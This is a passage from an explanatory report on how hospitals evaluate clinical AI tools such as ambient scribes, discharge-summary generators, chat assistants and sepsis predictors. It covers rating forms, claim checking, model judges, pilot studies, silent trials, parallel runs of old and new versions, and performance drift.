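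The rest of the product depends much more on local factors, such as templates, specialty and who is speaking. One Gold Coast clinician built a custom template and found that it took a lot of time and produced a worse note. Specialty matters because a scribe can only write down what someone says aloud. Memon and colleagues found that clinicians in fields that rely on a patient's history, such as endocrinology, changed more of the scribe's text, since much of what they needed was in the old record and never came up in the visit. *Beyond Time Saved* points to large differences in speech recognition accuracy between racial and dialect groups, although these results come from the recognition software alone and nobody has shown how much they affect finished notes. In Canada, *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six scribes and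 found that extra speakers, side conversations and complex conditions affected the accuracy of both transcripts and notes.

Record length affects how well summarising tools perform. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) note in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* that one in five patients admitted to hospital arrives with a record about as long as *Moby Dick*, and that models tend to lose details from the middle of long inputs. A summarising tool therefore faces a harder test at a referral centre with many such patients than at a small community hospital.

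Documentation habits also affect a tool's output. The university hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands, tested Epic's tool for drafting the hospital-course part of a discharge summary. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, explain that the tool received laboratory and imaging results only where clinicians had mentioned them in their notes. A hospital whose doctors leave results out of their notes would get less detailed summaries from the same software.

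So a hospital could reasonably rely on outside evidence for a general model's medical knowledge and spend its own effort on these other things. It should also check what the vendor counted as an error. Epic's sepsis figures looked good partly because of a definition, and a scribe's could too if the vendor did not count omissions.

### Reference sets and rating forms

A hospital that wants to repeat a test later needs a reference set, a fixed collection of real cases with answers that clinicians have agreed on. Cheng and colleagues built one from breast ultrasound reports at three Chinese hospitals to test whether models could find errors in them. Two senior physicians at each hospital independently labelled the error in each anonymised report, using categories fixed in advance. They discussed disagreements, and a third senior physician settled any that remained. The physicians finished labelling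 before any model ran, so no model's answer could influence the labels. The reports came from internal hospital systems, so developers are unlikely to have trained models on them.

The team also dropped 67 of 564 candidate reports because they contained more than one type of error. This gave each remaining report one correct label, but it made the test less realistic by excluding the reports that a hospital would arguably most want a tool to handle well.

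A visit note has no single correct wording, so clinicians building a test set for a scribe would have to agree on the facts a note must get right. For the woman with diabetes, the note would need to mention chest tightness on the stairs and the stopped metformin, and leave out a heart examination that never happened. The set also needs enough difficult visits, such as those with an interpreter or a talkative relative, to measure how well the scribe handles them.

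The choice of test cases can make a tool look better than it is. In Groningen, 1,065 patients went home during the study week, but only 300 had a finalised letter from a physician to compare with the tool's version. The team then excluded eight of these cases, six of them because the tool had failed to generate a summary. Those exclusions make sense in a study of writing quality, but in practice doctors would get no draft in 2% of cases (six of 300).

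The most common form for rating notes is the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, or PDQI-9. According to *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, a rater scores the note from 1 to 5 on whether it is up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, synthesised and consistent. Totals run from 9 to 45. The form was not designed to capture hallucinations, so people evaluating AI scribes often add items for hallucination and bias. Croxford and colleagues developed a version for summaries from language models, the PDSQI-9. Clinicians took an average of ten minutes to rate each summary with it.

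A high total score can hide a serious error. A note that scores 5 on eight items but 1 on accuracy still gets 41 out of 45. Totals also hid differences in Groningen, where eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries, one by a physician and one by a language-model tool, without knowing which was which. The median total was 14 out of 15 for both, but the tool's summaries scored lower on completeness. Both reviewers said they would trust the tool's summary in 85.3% of cases and the physician's in 95.5%. In nine cases (3.1%), both reviewers rejected the tool's summary.

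Raters also disagree with each other. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, pairs of doctors scored 31 summaries on eight PDQI items, and their average agreement was 0.19, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Groningen's raters, who had written definitions but no joint training, did much better on a different statistic, with 0.87 for the tool's total scores. A hospital should have two people score the same notes before it trusts either one's scores.

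### Claim checking and model judges

Claim checking assesses a text through many small questions instead of a general impression. The checker first splits the text into atomic claims, which *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) defines as single assertions that cannot be broken down further. The sentence "She stopped metformin two weeks ago because of stomach upset" contains three: that she stopped it, when she stopped it, and why.

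The checker then compares each claim with the source. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) allows three labels: supported, contradicted and not addressed. Certainty counts as part of a claim, so if the doctor said "possible angina" and the note has "angina", the checker labels the claim "contradicted". If the source never mentions a claim, the checker labels it "not addressed" even if it is medically plausible. This matters because the claims that language models invent are usually plausible.

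When a summary covers a patient's whole chart, a person can't realistically search the chart for every claim. The system in *VeriFact* (2025) uses a language model to extract claims from the summary and facts from the patient's notes. It stores the facts in a database and retrieves those relevant to each claim. If the search misses a relevant fact, a true claim can look unsupported.

Splitting a text into claims seems reliable, at least outside medicine. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors checked 410 claims by hand and found one that misstated the original text and 13 that made no sense without their context. The number of model calls needed is more of an obstacle. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) reports that checking one long document against another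 sometimes took more than 500 calls, and it limited the check to 25 notes for that reason.

Checking the claims in a note cannot find omissions, because an omitted fact produces no claim to check. To find them, the checker has to split the transcript into claims and look for each one in the note. Most of what people say in a visit doesn't belong in the note, so someone also has to decide which missing claims matter. That decision takes clinical judgement and is the hardest part of the method to automate.

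A model judge is a second language model that grades the first one's output, either claim by claim or on a rating form. Model judges are attractive because they are fast. Croxford and colleagues gave a judge the PDSQI-9 form, the patient's notes and the summary. The judge took 22 seconds and cost about five cents per summary, and its agreement with seven clinicians was 0.818, where 1 is perfect. The main test used 40 summaries. The team included people from Epic, which sells summarising tools.

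A later audit, *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026), had much less encouraging results. It tested six openly available models as judges of German hospital documents that experts had already rated. In letters to cancer patients, the best judge found 90% of the clinically harmful errors and the worst found 13%. The judge that found the most errors also had the lowest overall agreement with the experts, which suggests that it raised many false alarms. Swapping the order of two discharge summaries changed which one the judges chose as better in 17% to 34% of cases. All of the judges also favoured model-written summaries over human-written ones.

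These results are compatible because the two studies used different models, languages and tasks, and a judge can do well on one form and badly on another. Judges may also be weaker on omissions. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a study of answers to eye patients' questions, a judge's agreement with a senior ophthalmologist was 0.788 on accuracy and 0.436 on completeness. The two human raters also agreed less on completeness. A hospital that wants to use a judge should therefore first validate it on the hospital's own reference set, which should include errors that clinicians have already found, and count missed unsupported claims separately from missed omissions.

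### UC Davis: 356 notes out of 7,545

UC Davis Health, in California, piloted an AI scribe in July and August 2024. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31 volunteer physicians, most of them in family or internal medicine, used it for 7,545 notes. The project team asked each physician to rate ten drafts on each of two days, but most rated fewer than 20. Together they rated 356, or 4.7% of the notes.

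The form took a median of 38 seconds to fill in. It asked about four types of error: omissions, hallucinations, bias and accidental inclusions. An accidental inclusion is real information from the visit that the scribe got wrong or attributed to the wrong person, such as a spouse's anxiety medication recorded as the patient's. For each error, the physician rated the risk to the patient if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

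| Type of error | Notes affected | Notes where it was rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

The last column adds up to 23 serious errors in 19 notes (5.3% of those rated), because some notes had more than one. One draft for a patient with ankle pain included an instruction to start aspirin, which the doctor had not proposed. Another included an incorrect instruction to continue the current metformin dose, and a third left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed. Sixty-eight percent of the notes had no reported problem.

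UC Davis also combined the ratings into a quality score out of 4, which again shows how a total can hide serious errors. Each type of error could lower the score by at most one point, so a note with a single error of the worst severity still scored 3. Only 11 notes scored below 3, so at least eight of the 19 notes with a serious error scored 3 or more.

Serious errors appeared in 19 of 356 notes, a proportion of 0.053. The standard error is the square root of 0.053 × 0.947 / 356, or about 0.012, so a 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors either way runs from 3.0% to 7.7%. Wilson's method, which works better for small proportions, gives 3.4% to 8.2%. Applied to all 7,545 notes, Wilson's interval implies roughly 260 to 620 drafts with a serious error in two months.

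Whether the scribe passed depends on the rate of flawed notes the hospital had decided to tolerate. It passed if the limit was 10% and failed if the limit was 3%. If the limit was 5%, the hospital can't tell without rating more notes. Detecting a later change from this baseline takes even larger samples. The hospital also can infer very little about any one specialty from the interval. The ear, nose and throat doctors rated 26 notes and reported no errors, but by the same method their true rate of flawed notes could be as high as 13%.

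Even the range of 3.4% to 8.2% is too narrow, because the calculation treats the 356 notes as independent random draws. The notes came from a small group of doctors, and each doctor's speech habits and standards for judging severity affect all of that doctor's notes and ratings.

The vendor supplied a second measure, the share of words that physicians changed before signing, for 960 notes. The median was 9%, and physicians left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. Those notes may not have needed changes, since many drafts had no errors, but the study did not report whether they contained any. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The ear, nose and throat doctors, who had reported no errors, changed a median of 34% of the words. Much of the editing was evidently for style or layout, so the percentage is a poor substitute for checking the notes for errors.

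### Kaiser Permanente's pilot

Kaiser Permanente's test was far larger. Greene's *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation*, an article on the organisation's website, describes a ten-week pilot in early 2024 with more than 1,000 physicians and 63,000 patient encounters. Physicians could rate the draft from one to five stars after each visit, and did so for 14% of encounters, or about 8,800. Of those ratings, 78% were four or five stars and 7% were one or two.

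The quality team also received 1,252 responses to a modified PDQI questionnaire, two-thirds of them from primary care. The average score was 4.35 out of 5. Freedom from bias scored highest and thoroughness lowest, which fits the UC Davis finding that omissions were the most common error. Two team members read more than 3,600 written comments. A minority of users reported that the scribe left things out, made wrong assumptions or worked poorly when there were several speakers.

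The team passed these complaints to the vendor throughout the pilot, and the vendor quickly improved the tool. Such improvements are probably the most useful thing a large customer can get from a pilot. But physicians in week ten may have been rating a different version from the one rated in week one, in which case an average over the whole period doesn't describe either version. A hospital that wants a baseline from such a pilot should record the version behind each rating, or test again once the vendor has stopped making changes.

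Khang Nguyen, who co-wrote the Kaiser report, said the team had found "benefits and no evidence of harm". The feedback supports the benefits but is weaker evidence about harm, because an error that the physician overlooked would not lower the star rating, and 86% of encounters had no rating.

### The *Annals* comparison

Ashok Reddy and colleagues compared AI scribes with clinicians in a study for the Veterans Health Administration, published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026. Actors performed five primary care visits, and 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the same audio recordings. Thirty raters, who did not know which notes came from AI scribes, scored them on a modified PDQI-9 with ten items and a maximum score of 50.

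Human notes scored higher than AI notes in all five cases. *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (epocrates, 2026) reports averages of 42.2 for human notes and 34.8 for AI notes in a chest pain case, and 38.4 and 32.8 in a heart failure follow-up. The largest gap, 43.8 to 20.3, came in a back pain visit with background noise. That AI score is very poor, given that the lowest possible score is 10, and testing in a quiet room would not have revealed the problem. HealthDay (2026) reports that across all the cases, AI notes trailed most on thoroughness, by 1.23 points on the five-point scale.

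At Gold Coast, the scribe's notes scored slightly higher than the clinicians' own, at 37.1 out of 40 against 34.6. One senior clinician on the project team scored those 18 pairs, which is weaker evidence than scores from 30 blinded raters. The results may also differ because the Gold Coast doctors wrote their notes during a working clinic, whereas Reddy's note-takers had a recording and no patients waiting. A hospital deciding whether to buy a scribe needs a comparison like Gold Coast's, since the scribe would replace its doctors' ordinary notes.

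Federal Practitioner reports two limitations of the study. The researchers' contracts prevented them from interpreting the results for specific vendors, so buyers cannot use the study to choose a scribe. The researchers also scored unedited drafts, which clinicians have a chance to correct before the notes enter the record.

### Volunteers, self-review and missing ground truth

The UC Davis physicians were early adopters who had volunteered, and Kaiser's doctors also chose whether to use the scribe. Doctors who like a tool may forgive its mistakes, or may have learned to speak in a way that suits it. Reluctant doctors who speak less clearly could get worse notes. Low response rates also bias the ratings in a direction that is hard to guess, because some people rate only the notes that annoyed them and others skip rating on busy days, when drafts are worst.

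Both pilots also relied on self-review, in which doctors judged drafts about their own visits from memory. At UC Davis, the median gap between visit and rating was 3.9 hours. A doctor will readily notice an invented aspirin order, but one who has forgotten a remark the patient made on the way out won't notice that the draft omits it. Self-review therefore probably undercounts omissions, which were already the most common error on the list.

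Such a pilot lacks ground truth, an independent account of what was said, and this may change the results a great deal. Federal Practitioner mentions a 2025 study of five scribes, led by Taylor Anderson of Oregon Health & Science University, in which each case had on average three errors that could have done at least moderate harm. At UC Davis, physicians reported 59 errors of severity 3 or higher in 356 notes, about one for every six notes. Different products, harder cases and different ideas of "moderate" could explain part of that gap, and the UC Davis form counted each type of error only once per note. Even so, the doctors may well have missed some errors.

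Taylor and colleagues suggest that future studies have several reviewers compare notes with transcripts. This would help, but if the speech recognition software missed the patient's remark about her chest, the note would still match the transcript. Only the audio would show the error, and Kaiser does not keep it. A hospital could ask a small random sample of patients for permission to keep their recordings for a few weeks, have a second clinician check the notes against them, and then delete the recordings. At 15 minutes a visit, listening to 100 recordings would take 25 hours, not including the time needed to check the notes.

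## Silent trials and parallel runs

In a silent trial, the tool runs on live cases as it would in ordinary use, but the hospital hides its output from everyone giving care, so a bad tool can fail without affecting treatment. Evaluators later compare the output with what happened to the patients, or with what reviewers think the tool should have written. At UC Davis and Kaiser Permanente, by contrast, doctors saw the scribe's drafts from the first day of the pilot.

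The usual alternatives differ in which cases the tool handles and who sees its output.

| Method | Cases | Who sees the output | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Past records | Evaluators | Whether the tool can do the task on complete data |
| Silent trial | Live cases | Evaluators, afterwards | Whether it still works on data as they arrive |
| Volunteer pilot | Live cases of clinicians who chose to take part | Those clinicians | How the tool performs for willing users |
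| Staged rollout | Live cases, one department after another | All users in the departments reached so far | Whether care changes when the tool arrives, if nothing else changed at the same time |
| Randomised trial | Live cases, divided by chance | Users in one group only | Whether the tool caused the change |

### From live feed to verdict

A silent trial starts by connecting the tool to the data it would have in real use. Past records are tidier than live ones. For example, they may list a blood test under the hour when the nurse drew the sample, although the result reached the chart two hours later. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a live run adds to a test on past records by showing whether the inputs arrive reliably, whether more of them are missing in real time, and whether delays or the number of alerts would make the tool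 impractical. *DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes Stanford's system for running models inside its electronic record, recommends silent running to check the data connections, especially when the live data come from a different source than the training data.

The hospital then hides the output, preferably at the last possible step. In a trial at UC San Diego, the software wrote each patient's sepsis score into the record and triggered an alert for nurses. The team suppressed only the display of the alert, so the trial tested nearly every step. As in a pilot, the hospital also has to record each output's time and inputs and the version that produced it.

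Predictions stored during a silent trial can later be compared with patients' outcomes, but generated text needs reviewers, who ideally don't know who or what wrote each piece. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026), emergency physicians compared a model's one-sentence summary with a physician's for 99 past visits, without being told which was which. The same kind of review would work on text stored during a silent trial.

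The hospital should write a stopping rule before the first case, setting how many cases the trial will include, what result the tool needs to pass, and what would end the trial early. Without this rule, a team that likes the tool can keep extending a disappointing trial until it produces a good month of results. The rule should also cover hidden output that suggests a patient is in immediate danger. Withholding a sepsis alert is easy to defend while nobody knows whether the alerts are right, but becomes harder as evidence grows that they are.

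Hospitals differ on whether this work needs ethics approval. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says silent studies in the US typically qualify for a faster ethics review, though the review board must also decide whether the tool is a medical device. Singapore General Hospital's research office classed a trial of a chat tool as quality assessment, which needed no ethics approval.

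### Great Ormond Street's six months

Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, ran a silent trial of a fairly simple tool that uses a child's first day of hospital data to predict whether the stay will be short (one to three days) or long (four days or more). *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool, a random forest, which combines the predictions of many small decision trees. It was 88% accurate on 302 past patients.

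From January to June 2024, the hospital ran the model on all 1,052 admissions to its heart services. The model made each prediction on admission, and the hospital stored it where clinicians could not see it. The child's actual length of stay later showed whether the prediction was right.

Accuracy in the live run was 77.6%, although the paper's discussion section gives 76.6%. The error rate nearly doubled, from 12% in the earlier test to 22% in the live run, although Rigny and colleagues call the live results consistent with the earlier test. The model was wrong about roughly 236 admissions, compared with the 126 expected at the earlier error rate.

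A different mix of patients explains little of the fall in accuracy. In the earlier test, the model correctly identified 79% of short stays and 91% of long ones. The published rates imply that about 37% of the live admissions were short, compared with 27% of the test patients. That change alone would have lowered accuracy to about 87% (0.37 × 0.79 + 0.63 × 0.91). The rest of the fall came from worse performance within each group, with the model correctly identifying 70% of short stays and 82% of long ones in live use.

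Rigny and colleagues attribute the weaker results for short stays to how much these stays vary, particularly in children. The timing of the data may also have mattered. When preparing the past records, the team assumed that initial diagnosis codes existed before admission and assigned them to the first day. If staff entered some codes later, the model had information in the retrospective test that it lacked in the live run.

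The published methods name the measures but no accuracy at which the hospital would have rejected the model. Whether 77.6% is a pass is therefore a judgement made after the fact. (Predicting a long stay for every child would have been right about 63% of the time.)

An earlier trial, described in *The silent trial*, had a much clearer result. It tested a model for predicting obstructive hydronephrosis, in which a blockage makes an infant's kidney swell with urine. The model's AUC fell from 0.90 on past cases to 0.50 on live ones, which is no better than chance. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the balance between left and right kidneys, and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets. A routine software upgrade could also change the image format, long after a tool has passed its first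 trial.

### A method without agreed rules

Lana Tikhomirov of Adelaide University and colleagues reviewed silent trials from around the world in *Nature Health* in 2026. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), they found that teams differed hugely in how they ran the trials and what they measured. Some teams chose measures of little clinical use. Others reported the bare minimum and gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. No formal guidelines for silent trials exist, but Project CANAIRI, an international collaboration led by Melissa McCradden, is developing some.

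McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, list "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as other names for a silent trial. Some researchers also use these words for studies of past cases. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* reports a "retrospective shadow-mode" evaluation, which compared a language model's antibiotic choices with those of clinicians in 493 past admissions. Because it used past cases, it could not test a live data feed, and it recommends a prospective trial as the next step. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, describe the evidence from the silent-trial stage as conceptually unsettled.

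A vendor's statement that its tool "passed a silent trial" therefore gives a hospital little information by itself. The hospital should ask whether the cases were live, who could see the output, what the vendor compared the output with, and when the vendor chose the pass mark.

McCradden would like silent trials to become a mandatory part of adopting AI tools in medicine. This seems reasonable for prediction tools, since the hospital records the outcomes anyway, but it would be much more demanding for tools that write.

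### Why generated text is harder to test silently

Great Ormond Street could get each child's length of stay from its records without paying anyone to judge it, but records don't show whether a discharge summary was good. In Croxford and colleagues' study, clinicians took about ten minutes to rate a summary, so two raters would need about 350 hours to read 1,052 summaries. A hospital can instead review a sample or use a model judge, though both have limits.

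Reviewers also need a standard to judge the text against, and a clinician's version is an imperfect one. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which models extracted quality measures from hospital records. Nearly half of the disagreements between the models and the human extractors were human errors. A silent trial that counted every disagreement against the tool would have recorded about twice as many errors as the tool made.

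A chat tool is harder to test silently than a summarising tool, which can run automatically whenever a patient is admitted. The chat tool produces nothing until somebody types a question, and people who can't see the answers have little reason to ask. A live pilot supplies real questions, but it is no longer silent because users see the answers. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, gave 28 physicians at a university hospital in Brussels a working chat assistant for a month and collected 482 conversations.

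### Singapore: ask after deciding

Singapore General Hospital found a compromise for a chat tool that advises on preparing patients for surgery. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (Ke, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 35 of the hospital's own protocols in its instructions. Five nurses and five junior doctors in the pre-surgery clinic made their decisions as usual, asking a senior doctor when necessary. They could put the question to the tool and read its answer only after they had settled on a decision.

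The answer therefore came too late to affect that patient, but a nurse who found it persuasive might have remembered it when treating the next one. This design is a little less silent than Great Ormond Street's, but it produced 80 real questions.

Graders judged 78 of the 80 first answers accurate. The team then submitted every question twice more, and 232 of all 240 answers were accurate. The tool got one question wrong all three times, advising that empagliflozin, a diabetes drug, be stopped one day before surgery instead of three. The hospital's protocol gave the three-day rule for the whole drug class, but its only example was a different drug. When the team added empagliflozin by name, the tool answered correctly all three times.

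Ke and colleagues report that 235 of the updated tool's 240 answers were correct. This is the old total plus the three corrected answers, so readers cannot tell from it whether the new wording changed any other answer. They also treat the 240 answers as independent when testing whether accuracy exceeds 95%, and report a p-value of 0.018, the probability of doing at least this well if the true accuracy were 95%. But there were only 80 different questions. Counting each question once, with 79 right after the correction, gives a p-value of about 0.09, which is much weaker evidence.

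Experts in the trial also disagreed with each other on some questions. When two additional senior anaesthetists answered the same questions, agreement between pairs of seniors ranged from 0.61 to 0.78, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Where guidelines didn't cover a question, the graders accepted any safe and reasonable answer.

### San Diego: a language model behind an alarm

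UC San Diego Health reduced the difficulty by having its language model help decide whether to raise an alarm instead of writing for clinicians. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes adding the model to COMPOSER, the health system's own sepsis predictor. COMPOSER scores each emergency patient every hour from vital signs, laboratory results and other structured data, and an alarm is raised if the score is 0.75 or above. If the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, the language model searches the patient's notes for signs of sepsis and of 18 conditions that resemble it, and a formula ranks the possible diagnoses. An alarm is then raised only if sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

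The new system ran silently in two emergency departments from 1 May to 15 June 2024. The analysis covered 754 visits, 139 of them by patients with sepsis. The system caught 70.8% of the sepsis cases, and 58.2% of its alarms were correct. In the earlier test on past patients, these figures were 72.1% and 52.9%, so the system performed about as well on live notes, even though they are sometimes unfinished. The past patients came from the same departments only a few months earlier, which probably helped.

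On the same 754 visits, COMPOSER alone also caught 70.8% of cases, but only 25.1% of its alarms were correct. The new system's apparent large improvement was measured with scoring rules that favoured it. The team counted a success if sepsis ranked anywhere in the top five for a patient who had it, but counted a false alarm only if sepsis ranked first for a patient who didn't. Nurses would probably have received some false alarms that the new system's 58.2% leaves out.

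Two physicians on the research team also reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. Alarms for these patients might well have been useful, so assessing a prediction can require a clinician's judgement even when the outcome is recorded.

### What hidden output cannot show

At UC Davis, about 5% of the rated drafts had a serious error. If a silent trial at another hospital found the same rate, and doctors there went on to catch nine in ten of these errors before signing, about one note in 200 would enter the record with a serious error. If they caught half, it would be about one in 40. The hospital can't learn from the silent trial what share its doctors would catch, because no doctor has read a draft.

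A silent trial also cannot show whether doctors would come to rely on the drafts too much, or treat patients differently because of them. *High Time for Pathology AI* argues that hidden output can suggest where a tool might save time but cannot directly establish that it does. In Singapore, two junior doctors read the chat tool's answers and judged that these would help them decide better or faster 95% of the time, but nobody measured any decisions made with the tool's help.

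Showing the drafts produces evidence of how people use them, but that evidence can be ambiguous. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that a doctor who changes very little may have received an accurate draft or may not have checked it properly. A randomised trial can show whether the tool changed care, and *DEPLOYR* can randomise how the system directs a model's output.

A silent trial has one advantage over all later measurements of a prediction tool, which is that the tool's hidden output can't affect the outcomes used to judge it. Once nurses act on sepsis alerts, a patient who gets early antibiotics may never develop sepsis, and the alert that helped the patient counts as a false alarm.

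### A silent scribe

A silent trial of a scribe can hide the draft note from clinicians, but the scribe still has to record the visit. Some US states, including California, require everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to its recording. The cardiology clinic would have to ask patients to let a company process their visits for a note that nobody will use in their care. Some would refuse, and they may be the patients with the most sensitive things to discuss, so the trial could underrepresent those visits.

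The doctor would know about the recording too, and this could distort the results. Doctors who use a scribe learn to say their findings aloud ("your heart sounds normal"), but those still writing their own notes have no reason to. The silent scribe would then leave out findings that it would have included in real use. The clinic could ask doctors to speak as if they were relying on the scribe, but that would give them extra work with no benefit to them.

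Still, the clinic would get notes that doctors wrote without the scribe's help, which neither large pilot had. Reviewers could check the doctor's note and the scribe's note against the recording. Once the scribe is live, doctors mostly edit its drafts, so there is little chance to collect independent notes. For that reason alone, a few weeks of silent recording with a few dozen consenting patients might be worth the trouble.

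### Running the old and new versions together

For an update, the narrower question is whether the new version is worse than the old one. In a parallel run, both versions process the same live cases, but clinicians continue to see only the old version's output. Reviewers compare the two sets of outputs without knowing which version produced which.

Running both versions on the same visits makes the comparison much more sensitive. Suppose reviewers check 500 notes from each version and find an important fact missing from 25 of the old version's notes and 40 of the new version's. If the two sets of notes came from different visits, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty, even if the versions were equally good. In a parallel run, both versions write notes for the same 500 visits, and the reviewers might find that both failed on 20 of them. That leaves five visits where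 only the old version failed and 20 where only the new one did. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen only about four times in a thousand.

Some differences would appear even without an update, because a language model can answer the same input in different ways. In Singapore, four of the 80 questions got both right and wrong answers across three runs of the same tool. A hospital should run the old version twice on some of the cases to learn how much disagreement to expect from randomness alone.

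For a scribe, a parallel run is easier than a first silent trial because the microphone is already on and doctors already speak with it in mind, though the hospital should check that patients' consent covers a second round of processing. Software could also pick out facts that appear in only one of the two notes, so reviewers wouldn't have to read all 500 pairs in full. This would miss errors that both versions make, but the update didn't cause those. A parallel run is harder for a chat tool. The hospital can send a user's first question to both versions, but the user sees only the old version's answer, and the second question often depends on it.

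The hospital can't do any of this without the vendor. The vendor has to keep both versions running, send a copy of each recording to the new one before deleting the audio, return the hidden drafts separately, and label each draft with its version. It also has to pay for twice the computing or charge the hospital for it. The test environment in the Health Sector Coordinating Council's sample contract could work for this if it accepted live recordings. With 30 days' notice, a clinic of 20 doctors would have plenty of visits to compare, but its main shortage would be people to review them.

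Hospitals have reported such comparisons for prediction tools. San Diego scored the old and new versions of its own sepsis system on the same visits. The closest example for a vendor's update comes from four health systems, where Wong and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model while the first kept running in the background. Both teams could check results against a recorded diagnosis, which a hospital comparing two versions of a scribe would not have.

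A parallel run also requires the hospital to know that an update is coming. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, warns that an update can alter a tool's behaviour without any visible change to the surrounding product's code. By the time the hospital notices, the old version may no longer be available for comparison.

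## Drift, version changes and safety regressions

If a tool's discharge summaries get worse, hospital staff will probably blame drift, a gradual change in a tool's performance after deployment, whatever the cause. Before the hospital can do much about it, it has to find out whether the tool or its surroundings changed. A decline caused by a change to the tool itself is a regression, and going back to the earlier version should fix it. If the patients or their records have changed, the earlier version would probably now do just as badly.

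### Six kinds of change

*From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) makes a similar distinction for clinical laboratories, between the model provider's updates and local changes in analysers, reference intervals, report formats, patients and workflows. The two may need different monitoring and retesting.

| What changes | Gradual or sudden | Who can know |
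|---|---|---|
| Patients or records | Usually gradual; sudden if a new unit opens or a laboratory changes its report format | The hospital |
| Medical knowledge | Sudden with each new guideline, though outdated advice builds up gradually | Anyone who follows the guidelines |
| Users' behaviour | Gradual | The hospital, if it looks; the vendor may see signs in its editing data |
| Hospital settings | Sudden | The hospital's IT staff |
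| Version of the model or of the vendor's instructions | Sudden | The company that makes the change; the hospital only if somebody tells it |
| How the developer serves the model | Sudden, sometimes for only some requests | The model developer, and not always straight away |

Only the last three rows involve a change to part of the tool, so rollback won't help with the first three. The hospital makes settings changes itself, and they are usually the easiest to reverse.

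A vendor can add a new guideline to the text that a model receives, but the model may not fully apply it. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,709 revisions to clinical guidelines, giving 14 models the old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. The strongest model recognised 98.0% of the revisions but fully worked only 77.9% into its advice, although 91.6% of its answers were clinically correct. A model did the main grading. Two clinicians also checked 300 answers from a smaller model and found that 144 had failed to incorporate the revision fully, of which 61 were clinically wrong. A hospital that supplies a new guideline should therefore still test the model's advice.

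Changes in user behaviour are harder to spot because they can look like changes in the tool. If doctors gradually stop saying their examination findings aloud, the scribe's notes will contain less detail even though the software hasn't changed. If they read drafts less carefully, more errors will enter the record even though the drafts are as good as before.

"Serving" a model means running it on the developer's computers and sending its answers to customers. The developer can move a model to different hardware or change the software that distributes requests without altering its weights. A version number that identifies only the weights would stay the same after either change.

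### Does a general model decay?

Hospitals have learned to expect prediction models to get worse over time. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals can't assume this of general language models.

The argument starts with older models such as the sepsis score, which a developer fits to one task in a limited group of patients. The model always fits those patients a little too closely. Its performance will fall as populations and outcomes inevitably change, so hospitals sensibly monitor each model for the decline.

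The first premise does not hold for a general language model. Its developer did not train it to write visit notes for any particular population, and most clinical tasks probably lie outside its training data. There was never a close match between the training patients and the hospital's patients that could weaken over time. Kellogg and colleagues conclude that population change gives no reason to treat decay as inevitable. They therefore argue for monitoring abilities that several tools share, such as summarising, instead of monitoring each task separately.

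Kellogg and colleagues expect a language model to behave differently across populations, in ways that are not necessarily predictable. If so, a change in the mix of patients can lower average performance even without overfitting. Suppose a summarising tool leaves out something important in 4% of short records and 12% of long ones. If one record in five is long, the tool fails in 5.6% of cases. If the hospital then opens a transplant unit and the share of long records doubles, it fails in 7.2%. About 16 more patients in every thousand get a defective summary, even though the model and its failure rate on each kind of record are unchanged.

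A second problem is that other parts of the product may well fit particular data closely. For example, a vendor may have adjusted its instructions to the model until the notes looked right for a few early customers. Kellogg and colleagues also accept much of this, saying that overfitting has moved from training into prompts, context and workflow.

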